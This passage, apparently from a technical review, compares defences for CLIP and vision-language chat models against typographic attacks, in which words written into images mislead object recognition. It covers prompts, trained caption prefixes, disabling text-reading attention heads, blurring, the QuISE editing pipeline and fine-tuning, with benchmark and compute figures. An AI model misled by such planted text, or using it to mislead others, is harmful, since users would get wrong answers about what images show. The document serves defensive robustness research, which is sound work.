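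The developer should include the instruction only when the task is to recognise objects. A program that sorts products by type can tell the model to judge by shape, colour and material, while a program that reads price tags leaves this out. If users type their own questions, the program can first check whether each one is about objects or text, and add the instruction only to those about objects.

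A conditional instruction, such as "use writing in the image only if the question asks about it", would be simpler. It seems reasonable but appears to have no published tests. It also gives little guidance on a question like "What brand is this laptop?", where the writing is relevant evidence but could come from a misleading sticker. For such questions, a developer could ask the model separately what the object looks like and what the writing says, and send conflicting answers to a person for review.

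*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* trains an image encoder that receives the question along with the picture, using about 16.4 million combinations of picture, question and answer. This encoder also did better when the text mattered. On a small group of text questions in MMVP, a test built from pairs of similar pictures, it scored 66.7%, compared with 26.7% for an encoder of the same design that received no question.

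### Computing time

The three text remedies differ greatly in when they need computing time. Nearly all of DP's computing time goes into training. On an H200, a recent data-centre chip, Hufe and colleagues needed about 4 hours to train a prefix for ViT-B, 6 for ViT-L and 11 for ViT-H. Training for models larger than ViT-L ran out of memory, apparently on a smaller card with 24 gigabytes.

Captions that mention the writing need no training, but they add text recognition to the work on every picture.

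For a chat model, an instruction to ignore text adds only a few words to the request and almost no computation. A describe-first prompt makes the model write much more. Waseda and colleagues found that it doubled the time per answer, which they consider a problem for real-time use. An inspect-first prompt adds a separate step for the report, and the CLIP version by Qraitem and colleagues runs three extra programs on every picture.

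Using the prompt only for questions about objects also saves time. If describing the picture doubles the time per answer and 30% of the questions are about objects, the total time rises by 30% instead of 100%.

### Switching off the parts that read

Dyslexify and a newer method by Liu and colleagues change how CLIP's image encoder works, without any training. The encoder keeps one vector for each patch of the picture and an extra vector called the class token. Attention heads copy information from the patches into the class token, which becomes the image vector.

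Hufe and colleagues first checked where the encoder detects written words. They trained simple classifiers on the class token after each layer, some to recognise the object and others to recognise the added word. Information about the object built up gradually over the layers, while the word became recognisable abruptly in the second half. This suggested that a few heads in the later layers extract most of the information about the word, so switching them off might do little harm to object recognition.

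Dyslexify finds those heads as follows:

1. Add text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs, and measure what share of each head's attention to the patches goes to the patches with text.
2. Rank the heads by that share.
3. Starting at the top, set one head's contribution to the class token to zero. Leave it off if accuracy on attacked pictures improves.
4. Stop when clean accuracy would fall by 1 point or more, or after a run of about ten heads that bring no improvement.

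This switched off 8 of the 144 heads in ViT-B and 29 of the 288 in ViT-L. Accuracy on an attacked version of ImageNet-100 rose by up to 22.06 points, while clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell by less than 1 point. Clean accuracy fell slightly more on other datasets, by up to 1.74 points on aircraft.

Dyslexify suits medical pictures, because tasks such as classifying skin lesions rarely require reading text. Hufe and colleagues added misleading words to four collections of such pictures, which lowered a specialised CLIP model's accuracy by 12 to 23 points. Dyslexify recovered between 31% and 88% of the loss. It also slightly or moderately improved accuracy on pictures without the added words in three of the four collections.

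Liu and colleagues look for the same kind of head without using class labels. They take 1,280 photographs, add text at known places near the edges, and draw many random directions in each head's vector space. For one direction, let *V*ⱼ be how strongly patch *j* points that way, and *A*ⱼ the share of the class token's attention that goes to the patch. The total that reaches the class token is

$$F = \sum_j A_j V_j$$

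Attention shares come from a softmax over raw scores *s*ⱼ. Raising one score increases that patch's share and reduces all the others, so the total changes by

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(V_j - F)$$

This value is large when the head already attends to the patch and the patch has a larger component in that direction than the average. If the large values fall mainly on patches with text, the head is probably responding to the text. The method averages this value over the random directions and selects heads that score well above the others in their layer. In those heads, it makes the class token attend only to itself, so the token receives no information from the patches through them.

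Liu and colleagues compared the methods on five OpenCLIP models. The figures are average accuracies, in per cent, on photographs of labelled objects, their own edited ImageNet-100 pictures and clean pictures.

| Method | RTA-100 | Projection photographs | PAINT photographs | Edited ImageNet-100 | Clean ImageNet-100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No remedy | 55.1 | 51.3 | 54.8 | 57.7 | 81.5 |
| DP | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 81.4 |
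| Dyslexify | 67.0 | 67.6 | 70.1 | 72.8 | 81.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | 71.7 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 77.0 | 81.0 |

The newer method does best on average against every kind of attack and worst, by a small margin, on clean pictures. Dyslexify used a small sample of data in this comparison, but its published results with the full training set are only about 2 to 3 points higher. DP did better than the newer method with ViT-L on two of the three sets of photographs, but it did poorly with the largest model, raising accuracy on the projection photographs by less than 2 points.

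Liu and colleagues' method took 8 to 46 seconds per model to set up on an A100 chip. Dyslexify took 1 to 7 hours on the faster H200, although Hufe and colleagues say a much smaller sample of pictures gives nearly the same result. Neither method noticeably slows classification, but both require re-encoding any stored archive.

These methods do little for chat models. Liu and colleagues applied theirs to seven recent ones and raised average accuracy on questions about objects in attacked images by 0 to 1.7 points. Hufe and colleagues point out that this is likely because models like LLaVA also use the patch vectors, where the writing remains even if the class token no longer receives it.

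### Editing the picture

The simplest alternative is to find the writing and blur it. Hufe and colleagues tried this with standard text-detection software. On attacked ImageNet-100 pictures, blurring recovered 79% to 90% of the lost accuracy across five models, compared with 60% to 73% for Dyslexify. Blurring changed accuracy on clean pictures by less than 0.3 points. Combining the two methods was no better than blurring alone.

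This result is impressive for such a simple method, but the attack words were typed, which makes them easy to detect. The software might miss handwriting or a stylised logo. It also has to run on every picture, and blurring makes text unreadable.

QuISE tries to avoid losing useful text. It works in these steps:

1. The chat model lists the writing in the picture, and text-detection software locates it.
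2. The chat model selects the writing that could affect its answer to the current question. If there is none, it answers from the original picture.
3. Software removes the selected writing, and the chat model picks two replacement texts that have nothing to do with the question or the scene.
4. Software makes two edited pictures, one with each replacement, and the chat model answers the question for both.
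5. If the two answers agree, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the answer from the original picture.

The last step preserves the model's ability to read by comparing its answers to two edited pictures. If the question is about a sign, two different replacement words should lead to different answers, and QuISE then falls back on the original. With one edited picture and no comparison, Qwen2.5-VL retained only 40.46% of its reading performance, about half as much as with QuISE. The loss that remains with QuISE presumably comes from cases where the model gives the same wrong answer to both edited pictures, perhaps by guessing from the rest of the scene.

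Requiring three edited pictures to agree raised retention to 83.24% but lowered the recovery rate from 73.85% to 72.43%. On the other chat models too, QuISE had a recovery rate of around 70% and a harm rate of about 1% at most, both far better than with inspect-first prompting.

QuISE's drawback is the computation it requires. Based on a count of its steps, it calls the chat model at least five times whenever it edits a picture, and at least six if it falls back on the original. It also runs software to find, remove and redraw the text.

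Lu and colleagues also tested a version that deletes the selected writing instead of replacing it. Deletion was 0.9 to 2.5 points more accurate under attack than QuISE, but its reading retention was 37 to 42 points lower. QuISE is therefore worth its extra calls mainly when a system can't tell in advance which questions need the text. If it can, it can simply delete or blur the writing for object questions and leave the image unchanged for the rest.

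### Choosing a remedy

The choice depends mostly on how much of the model the user can change and whether anyone needs the writing.

| Access | Only objects matter | Writing matters too |
|---|---|---|
| Closed chat model | The prompt that tests best on that model, or blurring | A prompt or blurring for object questions only, or QuISE if the questions are hard to sort |
| CLIP captions, with stored image vectors | DP | DP captions for objects, plain captions for writing |
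| Full CLIP weights | The method of Liu and colleagues | DP, or a protected copy for objects and the original for reading |
| Full weights of a chat model | Training on attacked pictures | Training on both object and reading questions |

With **a closed chat model**, the first step is to measure how much written words reduce its accuracy without any remedy, because a strong model may not need one. If the drop is large, prompts are the easiest remedy to try, though their results vary too much between models to recommend one wording for all. Blurring or QuISE is the better choice when a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

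**If the user can change only CLIP's captions**, DP is the natural choice, especially for a large archive of stored vectors. If the system doesn't accept a custom vector, the user can instead write captions that mention the writing in the image.

For users who have **the full CLIP weights**, the newer head-selection method protects better than DP on average and takes less than a minute to set up. DP sometimes protects better, so it is worth comparing the two on a few hundred pictures before re-encoding a large archive. If people also search the archive for words written in the pictures, using a protected copy of the model requires storing a second set of vectors, while DP requires only a second set of captions.

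Users who have **the weights of a chat model** can train it, which has produced by far the best scores under attack. Waseda and colleagues needed only one pass through their 16,000 examples, so training takes modest compute. Including the reading questions hardly lowers accuracy on objects, so there is little reason to leave them out. The scores probably overstate how well the method works, though, because the training and test pictures used the same font and range of sizes and colours. It is worth testing a model trained this way on handwritten labels before relying on it.
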